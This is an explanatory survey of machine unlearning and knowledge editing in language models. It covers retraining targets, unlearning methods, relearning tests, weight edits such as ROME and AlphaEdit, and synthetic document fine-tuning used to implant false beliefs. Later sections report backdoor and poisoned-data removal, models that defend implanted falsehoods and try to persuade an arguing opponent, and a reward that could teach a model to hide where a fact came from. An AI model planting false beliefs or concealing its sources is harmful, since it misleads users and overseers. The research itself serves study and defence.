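Training a model on a driver's report changes a great many of its weights slightly, so a developer who wants to remove the report has no single entry to delete. She can only adjust the weights, and she needs a target for them. The usual target is the retrained reference, a model trained from scratch in the same way on everything except the forget set, which is the exact list of training examples whose influence she must remove.

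Training involves chance. Random starting weights and a random order of examples produce a slightly different model each time, so the reference is really a range of possible models, some more probable than others. Yoon and colleagues set out two definitions on this basis. Under exact unlearning, the procedure produces every possible model with the same probability as retraining would. Under approximate unlearning, the two ranges may differ by up to a chosen amount. A common version, which comes from privacy research, requires that for every set *S* of possible models

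Pr(unlearned model in *S*) ≤ *e*^ε × Pr(retrained model in *S*) + δ

and that the same holds with the two models swapped. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, no outcome can be more than about 10.5 per cent likelier under one procedure than under the other.

### A case in which erasure is exact

For very simple models, exact erasure costs almost nothing. Suppose someone fits a straight line through the origin to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6). The slope with the smallest squared error is the sum of the products *xy* divided by the sum of the squares *x*²:

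(1×1 + 2×2 + 3×6) / (1 + 4 + 9) = 23/14 ≈ 1.64

The first two points lie on a line of slope 1, and the third has pulled the line upwards. Removing the third point doesn't require another look at the other two. The leave-one-out formula uses only the old slope, the sum of squares (14) and the point itself:

new slope = old slope − (*x* × error) / (14 − *x*²)

The error is the point's height minus the line's height there, 6 − 69/14 = 15/14. The correction is therefore (3 × 15/14) / 5 = 9/14, and the new slope is 23/14 − 9/14 = 1. Refitting the line to the first two points gives exactly the same slope, so no test of the line could show that the third point was ever used.

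The formula works because the best slope depends on the points only through two sums, which are the same whatever order the points come in. Developers train deep networks in many small steps, each calculated from the current weights. The same three points can show what this changes if we start with a slope of 0 and, for each point in turn, add 0.1 × *x* × (*y* − slope × *x*) to it.

| Order of the points | Slope after each step | Size of the step for (3, 6) | Final slope minus that step |
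|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 6) | 0.10, 0.46, 1.85 | 1.39 | 0.46 |
| (3, 6), (1, 1), (2, 2) | 1.80, 1.72, 1.43 | 1.80 | −0.37 |
| (1, 1), (2, 2) only | 0.10, 0.46 | none | 0.46 |

If the third point came last, undoing its step gives the right answer, 0.46. If it came first, undoing its step gives −0.37, because the size of both later steps depended on the slope it had produced. For a line, one can correct this error because the later steps shrink the effect of the first to 54 per cent, whatever the slope. A deep network has no such fixed factor. How an early change affects a later step depends on millions or billions of other weights at that moment, and the change may alter the direction of later steps. The only general way to find its effect is to retrain the network by running the later steps again without the example.

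Yu, He and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that the order of training can make unlearning fail even in a linear model, if the model has more weights than it needs to fit the data. In their proof, two such models learn from the same two datasets in opposite orders, then undergo the same unlearning procedure, which uses only the forget set. After enough unlearning steps, the gap between the models' predictions grows exponentially. Both should match the same model retrained without the forget set, so at least one must end up far from it.

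Deep networks are too complicated for a proof of this kind, so the researchers tested language models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. They trained copies of each model on four datasets, changing only when each copy learned the dataset they would later remove, and then applied the same unlearning to every copy. Forgetting was usually slowest when that dataset had come last. In one 8-billion-parameter model, the average log-probability of the unwanted answers fell by 14.9 if the model had learned them first and by 2.9 if it had learned them last. In the two largest models, the effect on mathematical accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points depending on the order. In a smaller experiment, they removed one wording of an answer from six copies of a model. A paraphrase also became unlikely in two of the copies but survived in the other four.

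Yu and colleagues conclude that a method can't reliably match the retrained reference if it uses only the forget set and ignores the model's history. Their result doesn't cover methods that use the rest of the training data or prepare for deletion before training begins.

### How the main methods work

Retraining on shards is a method of the second kind. In the original 2021 version, SISA, the developer divides the data into shards, trains a separate network on each and combines their answers. She trains each network on its shard in slices and saves a copy before every slice. When someone withdraws an example, she reloads the copy from just before that example's slice and retrains only that network from there.

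The result is exactly equivalent to training the same sharded system without the example, but one large network trained on all the data would probably have performed better. Sharding also saves less retraining as requests accumulate. With ten shards, one request affects one shard, but ten requests for randomly chosen examples affect six or seven on average. The method doesn't help a developer who has already trained one large network.

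Gradient ascent works on an ordinary network. Training adjusts the weights to make the examples more probable, and gradient ascent runs this process in reverse on the forget set. In the line example, the slope starts at 1.64, and reversing the training on (3, 6) lowers it, moving the line away from that point. The slope passes 1, the right answer, and continues to 0 and below, because the third point doesn't indicate where to stop. In a language model, a long run of gradient ascent also ruins unrelated abilities, so developers usually stop early or add a second term that penalises changes on other data.

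Negative preference optimisation (NPO), from 2024, makes the push fade. If *r* is the current probability of an unwanted answer divided by its probability before unlearning began, NPO minimises the average of

(2/β) × log(1 + *r*^β)

where the developer chooses β. The push on each answer is then 2*r*^β / (1 + *r*^β) times as strong as in gradient ascent. At the start *r* is 1, and the two methods push equally hard. With β set to 1, an answer that has become a hundredth as likely as before gets only about 2 per cent of the original push. This makes the process more stable, but the point at which it slows down depends on β and the original model. It has no connection with how likely the answer would be after retraining.

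Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), also from 2024, changes the network's activations. For text in the forget set, it adjusts the weights so that the activations in a chosen layer, *M*(*x*), move towards a random vector *u* multiplied by a constant *c*. For other text, it keeps them close to those of the original model, *M*₀(*x*). It minimises

‖*M*(*x*) − *cu*‖² on the forget set, plus γ‖*M*(*x*) − *M*₀(*x*)‖² on the rest

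where γ sets how much weight the second aim gets. Later layers then receive something close to noise whenever the unwanted subject comes up.

Of these four methods, only retraining on shards aims at counterfactual erasure. Yoon and colleagues class gradient ascent and NPO as ways to suppress outputs, and RMU as a way to make the network unreliable on chosen subjects. A model that had never seen the forget set would make the same sort of guess about its subject as about anything else unfamiliar, and would not have random activations when someone mentioned it. Training a model to refuse certain questions or filtering its output resembles retraining even less, and a filter leaves the weights unchanged.

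### Removing examples or removing what they show

A retrained reference also depends on which examples are in the forget set. The courier firm might list one report of the dog in Mill Lane when the training data contains twelve. Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish untraining, which would remove the effect of that one report, from unlearning, which would have to remove the effect of all twelve. After untraining, the model would still have learned about the dog from the other eleven.

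Two quantities determine how much untraining should change a model's predictions. An example's self-influence is the probability that a model trained on it predicts its label, minus the probability that a model trained on everything else does. Suppose a photograph of a cat is mislabelled "chair". Perhaps 95 per cent of models trained with the photograph reproduce that label, but only 1 per cent of models trained without it do, so its self-influence is 0.94. For an ordinary, correctly labelled photograph of a cat, the figures might be 99 and 98 per cent, and the self-influence 0.01. Cross-influence is the same difference measured on an example other than the one left out of training.

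If both are low, perfect untraining leaves the model nearly unchanged. If only self-influence is high, the model should lose only the listed examples. If both are high, it should get worse at other examples too. A procedure that returns the model unchanged can therefore be correct untraining, even if someone wanted it to remove a behaviour that remains.

The difference matters most when someone has found only part of the harmful data. Triantafillou and colleagues cite 2024 experiments on corrupted training data, in which methods designed for untraining failed badly when researchers listed only some of the corrupted examples. Retraining doesn't solve this problem because, as Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion*, the new model will learn the same bad behaviour from any poisoned examples that nobody has identified.

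Unlearning in this sense has a definite target only if some part of the data is responsible for the behaviour. Triantafillou and colleagues accept that many general abilities can't be traced to a particular part of the data. An image model learns to detect edges from nearly every picture in its training data, so it isn't useful to ask what the model would be like without the pictures that taught it edges. With large language models, researchers often don't know what was in the training data, and the examples they choose to represent a behaviour may never have been in it.

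### Whether derived capabilities must go too

Even when the forget set is complete, there is disagreement about how much else should be removed. Yoon and colleagues use the term "derived capability" for an ability that came from the forget set but extends beyond its examples, such as a general improvement in mathematics from training on unauthorised solutions. In their view, this improvement must be removed if the reference model, retrained without the forget set, would lack it. By the same rule, if other data would have produced the same improvement, a method that destroys it has removed too much.

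One reply is that stopping the model from answering is often enough. A patient whose notes ended up in the training data mainly wants nobody to be able to read them, and may not care whether they made the model slightly better at medicine. Yoon and colleagues agree that preventing disclosure is worthwhile and sometimes sufficient, but they object to calling it unlearning, because the word suggests a guarantee that the method doesn't provide.

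Cost is the more practical objection, since hardly anyone can afford to retrain a leading model just to see how it would have turned out without the forget set. Yoon and colleagues answer that a developer can use a substitute and say what it is, such as a copy saved before the model was trained on the forget set, or a smaller model retrained without it. This is reasonable, but a small model may not show whether a large one would have gained the ability anyway. An accusation that a developer kept the benefit of unauthorised data would therefore often be impossible to prove or disprove.

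Others doubt that the retrained model is the right target. It might invent an answer where the original gave a correct one, and it might still produce a "forgotten" fact because another document contained it. Yoon and colleagues reply that both would be correct results of removing only the forget set's influence, and that a developer who wants the model not to answer is setting a policy. Yu and colleagues call the retrained reference an ill-posed target for methods that see only the forget set. Their theorem shows that those methods can't reliably reach the target, but it doesn't address whether a person who withdraws data is entitled to a model that does.

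A last suggestion is to keep the broad word "unlearning" and add labels such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning". Yoon and colleagues would accept this if each label had its own standard of evidence. Triantafillou and colleagues think these two labels are ambiguous, because removing one piece of data can change nothing, remove only that piece or remove a whole concept.

The argument about derived capabilities seems right as a reading of "as if the model had never seen the data", but it doesn't settle whether a particular request should go that far. A publisher whose books improved a rival's product has a reason to want the improvement removed, but the patient may not.

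### What unlearning leaves behind

Poisoned data is a good test of whether unlearning has removed wider effects, because researchers know in advance what the retrained reference would do. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a small patch to some training images and gives them a wrong label, so that the model later mislabels any image with the patch. A model that had never seen those images should not respond to the patch. In 2025, Pawelczyk and colleagues tested unlearning methods with forget sets made up entirely of poisoned examples. Yoon and colleagues report that the methods often failed to remove the poison's effects, across several kinds of attack and model.

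*MUBox* (2025) reports tests of removing poisoned data from an image classifier. In some tests an attacker had planted backdoors, and in others the attacker had only swapped labels. Success varied greatly with the type of attack and its settings. One method kept the classifier accurate after removing 2,500 mislabelled images, but not after removing 5,000. The tests assumed the developer had found all the poisoned data, which is the easier case.

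Some ordinary facts also survive removal better than others. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2026) asked whether a fact's links with other facts predict whether it leaks. They call these links entanglement, and estimated them from how often names appear together in the Harry Potter books and in Wikipedia articles about US senators. A question scores higher if it mentions more names and if those names are closer to the most central ones. A name's contribution to the score is multiplied by 0.85 for each extra link between it and the nearest central name.

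They compared two methods on four models. One, from 2023, trains the model to continue the relevant passages with generic text. The other combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other answers. Before unlearning, the models answered high-scoring questions correctly more often than low-scoring ones, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. After training on generic text, the correlations fell to between 0.16 and 0.33. After gradient ascent, they were negative in all eight combinations of model and subject, between −0.14 and −0.25.

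Shah and colleagues attribute the reversal to shared weights. Gradient ascent on many related facts repeatedly changes the weights they share, so it does the most damage to the best-connected facts. Training on generic text may hide the connections without removing them. To test for cause and effect, the researchers reworded questions to raise or lower their scores while still asking for the same fact.

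| Change to the question | Correct answers after training on generic text | Correct answers after gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| Low score, raised | 11% → 69% | 13% → 4% |
| High score, lowered | 74% → 12% | 37% → 62% |

The changes are large and go in the predicted directions, but the explanation is less certain than they make it seem. Raising a question's score means adding more names to it, and those names may work as hints. Two other results fit badly with the negative correlation. Before the rewording, models that had undergone gradient ascent correctly answered 37 per cent of high-scoring questions and 13 per cent of low-scoring ones. Questions that appealed to authority ("As a Hogwarts records official...") had the highest average scores, yet after gradient ascent they drew out more facts than plain questions did in all eight combinations.

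The practical finding may hold up better than the theory. A statistical model predicted which questions the neural network would still answer correctly, using each question's score and wording, the network and the removal method. Given one question the network still answered correctly and one it didn't, the statistical model ranked them correctly up to 83 per cent of the time. It did less well on a subject it had not been fitted to. A developer could use such predictions to decide where to look for leaks first.

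### Reasoning that contains the missing answer

Some recent language models write out their reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. In *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) applied RMU to two such models and tested them on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects. Another language model judged whether each trace contained relevant knowledge, ruled out a wrong option or pointed to the right one. The last column of the table shows the average score on three mathematics and science tests.

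| Model and treatment | Correct final answers | Traces that leak | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, original | 61.8% | 72.5% | 52.7% |
| The same after RMU | 30.7% | 19.7% | 49.5% |
| 14 billion parameters, original | 75.7% | 86.5% | 65.7% |
| The same after RMU | 30.6% | 31.2% | 48.9% |

Random guessing among four options would get 25 per cent right, so the final answers alone suggest that little knowledge remains. But nearly a third of the larger model's traces still revealed some of it. The larger model also lost much of its reasoning ability, and NPO reduced that ability to zero on all three tests.

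Making the model skip its reasoning barely helped, because it often put the same material into the text that followed. Wang and colleagues had more success when they also applied RMU to the reasoning traces, while keeping the model's activations on worked mathematical problems close to their original values. The share of traces that leaked fell to 1 per cent in the smaller model and to zero in the larger, and the reasoning scores recovered to 52.6 and 63.0 per cent. Without the mathematical problems, the smaller model's reasoning score fell to zero. Wang and colleagues did not test whether further training would bring the knowledge back.

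### How quickly the lost ability comes back

A mouse that relearns an extinguished fear faster than it first learned it must have kept something, and researchers can test a network in a similar way by training it further. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, ran this test on harmless material. They trained a small language model on English and Korean text, and a reference model of the same design on the English text alone. In a parallel experiment, one model learned all four operations of arithmetic and its reference learned only addition and subtraction.

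The researchers then tested unlearning under ideal conditions. Ordinary methods can only approximate how the reference would behave, but here the researchers trained the first model directly on the reference's outputs, on both the wanted and the unwanted material, until the two behaved almost identically. When they then trained both models on Korean text, the one that had once known Korean improved much faster. The same happened with multiplication and division.

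The matched model came very close to counterfactual erasure in its outputs, but its weights still held something that the reference model's did not. No test of its answers on this material would have shown the difference. The result also counts against any definition of approximate unlearning that compares only behaviour, unless that includes behaviour after further training. The models had only about 100 million parameters, and half of their training text was in the unwanted language, so unlearning a few private records in a much larger model might give different results.

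### Filtering the data or training a fresh network

The English-only reference shows what filtering can achieve. If a developer removes the unwanted material before training, the network has no hidden knowledge of it that would speed up relearning. But the developer has to recognise the material among perhaps trillions of words, and the network will be trained on any she misses. If a removal request arrives after training, filtering also requires retraining the network from scratch.

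Lee and colleagues propose distillation as a method that takes less compute. In distillation, a new network, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. They first suppressed the unwanted ability in the teacher with an ordinary unlearning method, then trained a student with random starting weights on the teacher's outputs. Whatever remained hidden in the teacher's weights mostly didn't pass to the student. The student relearned Korean or multiplication much more slowly than the teacher did, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

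The student's performance depends on how well the first step worked. After RMU removed multiplication and division, the teacher's accuracy was 6.8 per cent on them and only 62 per cent on addition and subtraction. With a method that trains the model to spread its guesses evenly, the figures were 1.3 and 80 per cent. The RMU teacher's student also resisted relearning less well than the other student, though better than its own teacher.

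Training a student from nothing is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the teacher's weights partway and repairing them:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × random noise

If α is 0, the weights stay as they are, and if α and β are both 1, the network starts from scratch. The damaged network then learns from the outputs of the undamaged one until it recovers the abilities it was meant to keep. With a larger α, the network was slower to relearn what had been removed, but the repair took longer. At the strongest setting, the network resisted relearning as well as one trained on perfectly filtered data. This took 60 to 80 per cent as much computing as training that network and required labels on only 0.01 per cent of the training data.

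Results on a more realistic model were weaker. In Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, the procedure made hazardous knowledge harder to recover but lowered the score on a test of general knowledge by 4.9 points on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the network with too little text, 0.015 per cent of the amount Google had trained it on. A company with the original data and more computing power could test this.

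Distillation also preserves any effects of the data that still appear in the teacher's outputs. If a teacher no longer repeats the unauthorised mathematical solutions but still solves problems better because of them, the student can learn that improvement from its outputs. Even if the student were slow to relearn the solutions, that would not prove their influence was gone.

Removing that influence exactly means retraining the student as well as the teacher. *Efficient Verified Machine Unlearning For Distillation* (2025) extends retraining on shards to do this with less computation. The developer trains several teachers on separate data and divides the student into parts. Each part learns from its own group of teachers, which are added one at a time. If an example is withdrawn from one teacher's data, the developer retrains that teacher, then retrains one part of the student from the stage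 when that teacher was added. If every part had learned from every teacher, all the parts would need retraining. As with the original method, the developer has to set this up before training anything.

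## Changing a single belief in a neural network

Sometimes a developer wants to replace what a model has learned rather than just remove it. If the dog at 14 Mill Lane moves next door to number 16, the courier firm wants its model to warn drivers who deliver to number 16 and stop warning those who deliver to number 14. Researchers call this kind of replacement knowledge editing, or belief editing when they care about how the model uses the new information.

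### What counts as a model's belief

Training can make almost any model repeat a sentence. If the firm's model says that the dog lives at number 16 but still plans a delivery there without a warning, it has learned little more than the sentence. Early tests of editing mostly checked whether the model's answers were consistent with the edit when it was asked the original question, paraphrases of it, and questions one logical step away.

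In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) use three more demanding criteria for what they call belief depth. The first is generality, meaning that the model should use the new information in tasks and reasoning that only indirectly involve it. The second is robustness, meaning that the model should stick to the claim when it thinks for longer or when someone argues against it. The third is internal representation, meaning that the model's activations for the claim should resemble those for things it learned in ordinary training.

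Robustness is the least obvious of these tests, since a person can sincerely believe that it is Tuesday and change their mind on seeing a calendar. It is still useful for an implanted belief, because a model that drops the claim at the first challenge may only have been acting as if it believed it.

Whether "belief" is the right word is disputed. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has a belief if treating it as a believer is a good way to predict what it does, so a model could qualify on its behaviour alone. One objection is that a language model learns from millions of writers who disagree with one another, and can imitate any of them. A sentence it produces might express a character's opinion, and the model might have no settled opinion of its own. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, avoid the dispute by saying that a model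 "believes" a fact if it behaves as though it does. That definition is enough for practical tasks such as planning deliveries, but it can't distinguish a model that believes a fact from one that convincingly acts as if it does, which is one reason researchers also examine activations.

### Treating a layer as a table

ROME, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, made it possible to change one fact by a direct calculation on the weights. It begins with a method for finding where the model recalls the fact, called causal tracing. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, describe it as a comparison of three runs:

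1. The model reads a prompt about a subject, such as the browser Chrome, and gives the right answer. The researchers save its activations.
2. They add random noise to the numbers that represent "Chrome", and the model usually gets the answer wrong.
3. They repeat the noisy run but restore the saved activations at one position and a few layers. If the right answer becomes likely again, those activations were carrying information that the model needed.

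The tracing points to the last token of the subject's name, in the early to middle layers. It points in particular to the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a layer that processes each token separately. ROME treats one weight matrix in this part as a table that turns keys into values:

*Wk* = *v*

Here *k*, the key, is a list of numbers that represents Chrome. *W* is the weight matrix, and *v*, the value, is the list of numbers that comes out, which represents something about Chrome, such as that Google developed it. To make the model answer "Apple", ROME first searches for a new value, *v**, that would produce this answer. It then changes the matrix so that the old key leads to the new value:

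*W′* = *W* + (*v** − *Wk*)(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*)

*W′* is the edited matrix, and *v** − *Wk* is the change needed in the output. *C* summarises the keys that occur in a large sample of ordinary text, *C*⁻¹ is its inverse, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. Multiplying *W′* by *k* makes the last part of the formula equal 1, so the result is exactly *v**. Mathematicians call this a rank-one update because the added matrix is a single column multiplied by a single row.

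The formula also shows how an edit can affect other facts. Suppose each key has only two numbers and *C* makes no difference. The key for Chrome is (1, 0) and the key for Firefox is (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 0.6, so the output for Firefox moves by 60 per cent of the change intended for Chrome. The output for a key of (0, 1) wouldn't change, because the same calculation gives zero. In practice, *C*⁻¹ reduces the effect on directions that many keys share, but it can't remove every overlap.

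MEMIT, a 2023 method from the same group, calculates one update for a batch of facts and spreads it over several layers. AlphaEdit, from 2025, collects keys for knowledge that should stay the same and allows only changes that give zero, or nearly zero, when multiplied by those keys. In the example, it would multiply the change by the row (1, −0.75) instead of the simple version's (1, 0). The new row still gives 1 for Chrome, but for Firefox it gives 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. With only two numbers per key, it could not also protect a third fact. Real keys have thousands of numbers, but a model also stores far more facts than anyone can list.

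In *SUIT*, Park, Kim and Jo (2025) tested how well this protection works after many edits. They made 1,000 edits to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in batches of 100, then checked whether the model gave the new answers and still gave correct answers about neighbouring facts, such as the developers of other Google products.

| Method | New answers given | Neighbouring facts kept |
|---|---|---|
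| MEMIT | 76.2% | 28.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 97.3% | 31.0% |
| SUIT | 99.7% | 74.2% |

AlphaEdit nearly always changed the target fact, but more than two-thirds of the neighbouring facts were lost. On a common, more lenient test, which checks only whether the model gives the old answer a higher probability than the new one, AlphaEdit passed for 72.7 per cent of neighbouring facts. The results also depended on how the edits were sequenced, and MEMIT scored zero on both measures when the researchers made the same 1,000 edits one at a time.

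SUIT, their own method, removes from each key the features it shares with many other names, such as those that mark a word as a proper noun. They found that MEMIT and AlphaEdit affected neighbouring facts mostly through these shared features. SUIT largely avoids this, but damage still accumulates. After 5,000 edits, it kept only 19.5 per cent of neighbouring facts, compared with 12.8 per cent for AlphaEdit.

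### Where a fact seems to be stored

In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues reported that causal tracing results gave almost no indication of which layer was best to edit, even though the layers that tracing identifies as most important for a fact seem the obvious ones to change.

Park and Jo compared masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks across a whole passage instead of writing from left to right, with ordinary language models. In both, tracing identified the last token of the subject in the early to middle layers, and editing worked best in roughly the same region. In the diffusion models, editing was much less effective at positions after the subject. The best layers to edit were not exactly the ones tracing had identified, and editing worked over a wide range of layers, so Park and Jo chose their layers by testing them.

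Tracing and editing may succeed at different layers because they test different things. Tracing identifies activations that can restore an answer when the model has lost information about the subject. Editing changes weights, and a fact may depend on weights in many layers, where a change to any of several could be enough to override it. The fact may not be stored in any single part of the network, so a successful edit in one place is poor evidence that the old fact is gone.

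### Following one edit through its consequences

Suppose someone edits a model to say that the astronaut Sally Ride is the musician Prince's sibling. Several of its other answers should change, and many more should stay the same. The RippleEdits benchmark sorts these ripple effects into six kinds. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) also uses Prince's sibling to explain several of them. The table applies the six kinds to the Sally Ride edit and gives scores that Park, Kim and Jo measured on 100 edits about well-known subjects.

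| Question after the edit | Right answer | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is Sally Ride's sibling? (logical generalisation) | Prince | 18.8% | 21.0% |
| What is the profession of Prince's sibling? (compositionality I) | Astronaut | 25.6% | 48.2% |
| Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? (compositionality II) | Sally Ride | 0% | 0% |
| Who is the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? (subject aliasing) | Sally Ride | 13.1% | 100% |
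| Who are Prince's other siblings? (preservation) | The same people as before | 7.4% | 100% |
| What instrument did Prince play? (relation specificity) | The same as before | 22.0% | 59.7% |

Prince founded Paisley Park Records, so the third question requires the model to identify him before it can use the edit. Neither method passed any test of this kind. One likely reason is that the edit takes effect when the model processes the subject's name at a particular layer, and this question doesn't contain the name. By the time the model identifies him, it may have passed the edited layers.

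The scores need some caution, especially those of exactly 0 and 100 per cent. RippleEdits sensibly leaves out questions that depend on facts the model didn't know before the edit, since a model that never knew who founded the label can't be expected to answer the third question. But this selection means that the scores describe only facts the model already recalled well, and a row may depend on very few questions. Similarly, Park and Jo point out that tests of whether neighbouring facts survive depend partly on what the model could recall beforehand, so one should compare the result with the score before editing.

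In a larger experiment, the wanted and unwanted effects were both common. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, measured both for five methods on GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters. On average, 62.5 per cent of the related facts that should have changed did so, but the model lost 64.7 per cent of the facts it should have kept. In their main comparison, which used 839 edits, they gave every method some of the related facts to edit directly, so the scores aren't comparable with those in the table.

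Retrieval, in which software finds the new fact in a store and adds it to the prompt, can work better than editing the weights. In *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.44 on RippleEdits questions with retrieval, compared with 0.17 with AlphaEdit and 0.15 with ROME, though retrieval still failed more often than it succeeded. A fact in the prompt is available throughout the model's reasoning, whereas a weight edit has to take effect at the right moment.

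### Predicting which unrelated facts will change

RippleEdits tests facts connected to the edited one. An edit can also disturb unrelated facts. For example, changing a politician's office might alter an answer about music. Nobody can test every fact stored in a model after each edit, so it would help to predict which ones are at risk.

Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, propose a simple measure called CLaRE. For each fact, they record the model's activations at the last token of the subject, in the deepest of the layers that causal tracing links with recalling facts. They then calculate how closely the activations for two facts point in the same direction:

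CLaRE(*i*, *j*) = (*hᵢ* · *hⱼ*) / (‖*hᵢ*‖ ‖*hⱼ*‖)

Here *hᵢ* and *hⱼ* are the activations for the two facts, and ‖*h*‖ is the length of *h* when its list of numbers is treated as an arrow. The score is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. By the same calculation, the invented keys for Chrome and Firefox would score 0.6. A high score indicates that the two facts are entangled, which here means that they share internal structure. Shah and colleagues had only estimated entanglement from text.

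The researchers made edits with five methods, including ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on three models. They edited one fact in each of 1,000 pairs and measured how much the model's output changed for the other. The correlation between the CLaRE scores and the size of the change ranged from 0.70 to 0.92, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking. An older measure, which compares how training on each fact would change the weights, had correlations of only 0.31 to 0.69 and took almost three times as long to compute.

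These correlations are strong, though probably somewhat higher than a developer would see in practice. Baser and colleagues chose the pairs to cover a wide range of disturbances in a trial with AlphaEdit, and randomly picked pairs might be harder to rank. They also measured how far the output moved, not whether the answer became wrong. The most practical use of CLaRE is to choose which facts to check or protect. Before changing a fact about Chrome, a developer could rank thousands of other facts by CLaRE score and add the highest-scoring ones to the list that AlphaEdit tries to preserve.

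### Training on documents that take the new fact for granted

A developer can also teach a model a new fact much as it learned everything else. In synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which researchers at Anthropic described in April 2025, the developer trains the model on thousands of invented documents written as though the fact were true. Slocum and colleagues tested a version of this with false facts, such as the claim that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F (the usual temperature is 350 °F).

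The researchers began with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, including background and likely consequences. A language model used this description to plan different types of document, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers, then wrote and revised 40,000 of them at a cost of about $80 per fact. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the mixture.

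Models trained on paraphrases of the original description answered direct questions about as well as models trained on varied documents, but they were much worse at using the fact in other contexts. Asking the models only for the normal baking temperature would not have revealed the difference.

### How deep the implanted beliefs go

Slocum and colleagues compared SDF with AlphaEdit and with a prompt that asserted the false fact. They wrote 20 versions of the prompt and used the most persuasive one. They tested 24 false facts of four kinds, from plausible news to basic errors in science.

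To test generality, the researchers set tasks that were related to the false fact but didn't ask about it directly. In the cake example, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in a commercial bakery, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one. The SDF models and the prompted models generally used the false fact, even when the task was several steps removed from it. A false law of gravity, for instance, affected one model's estimate of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. AlphaEdit did badly on these tests, but it was at a disadvantage. It changes links between short phrases, so the researchers had to break each detailed story into many separate statements.

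To test robustness, the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a passage that assumed the false fact, and had another language model argue with it over four turns. The prompted models often abandoned the false belief, but the SDF models mostly did not, and some tried to persuade their opponent. Longer reasoning made little difference to six implanted beliefs in another model, although the researchers limited it to about 1,200 tokens because the model began to repeat itself beyond that.

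False claims that contradicted basic knowledge were the hardest to implant. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. It is hard to give a simple yes or no to whether this model believed the claim. More generally, the probability that the original model assigned to a false answer predicted fairly well whether SDF would succeed.

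The tests of internal representation used probes, which are simple classifiers that learn to use the model's activations to tell true statements from false ones. A probe trained on general knowledge usually classified the implanted facts as true. But it also classified facts given in a prompt as true, and the model often abandoned those under pressure, so passing this test is weak evidence of belief. In a harder test, the researchers put 20 false and 20 true facts into a smaller model and trained probes specifically to find the false ones, always testing a probe on a fact left out of its training.

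| Kind of false fact | Example | Result of the stricter probe after SDF |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Missed all of them |
| Event before it ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join LIV Golf in 2022 | Missed 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Detected them |
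| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Detected them |

The probe's ability to detect the false facts doesn't prove that the model disbelieved them. The invented documents used words of surprise more often than ordinary web pages, and the probe may have picked up on this unusual style. The true facts had also come from invented documents, which should have made such clues less useful, but Slocum and colleagues don't rule them out.

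SDF also has ripple effects. Without precautions, a model tended to bring up its new fact where it didn't belong. One model trained on a false history of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, worked the drug into the plot when asked for help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson. Mixing ordinary web pages into the training data reduced this problem. So did marking each invented document with a short label, which taught the model to raise the subject mainly when the label was present.

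### A false fact that lasts as long as the prompt

SDF requires a separate round of training for every new fact. Sutradhar and Roger tried to train one model that would believe any false fact put in a marked place in its prompt. They took invented documents about thousands of false facts, put the relevant fact in that place before each document, and trained the model to write the document. They then gave it facts that had not been in its training.

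An answer counted as a success only if it followed the false fact and neither the answer nor the reasoning mentioned the prompt as the source. On simple questions, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's success rate rose from 9 per cent before training to 65 per cent with 100 training facts and 86 per cent with 10,000. On some questions about causes and estimates, the trained model came close to a model trained by SDF on the particular fact. It was weaker when a user pushed back, and it more often gave the prompt as its source on practical tasks.

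Facts about events after the end of the training data had been the easiest to implant with ordinary SDF, but here they were among the hardest. Sutradhar and Roger suggest that the model had no prior knowledge of these events, so it attributed the information to the prompt.

The researchers also used the Jacobian lens, which translates activations in a middle layer into words they make the model more likely to produce. When the original model had a false fact in its prompt, words such as "false" and "incorrect" were prominent. In the trained model, these words were about as rare for false facts as for true ones. This is better evidence of belief than the model's answers alone, particularly because the researchers had also tried rewarding the model for not mentioning the prompt. They acknowledge that such a reward could teach a model to hide where it got a fact without strengthening its belief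 in the fact.

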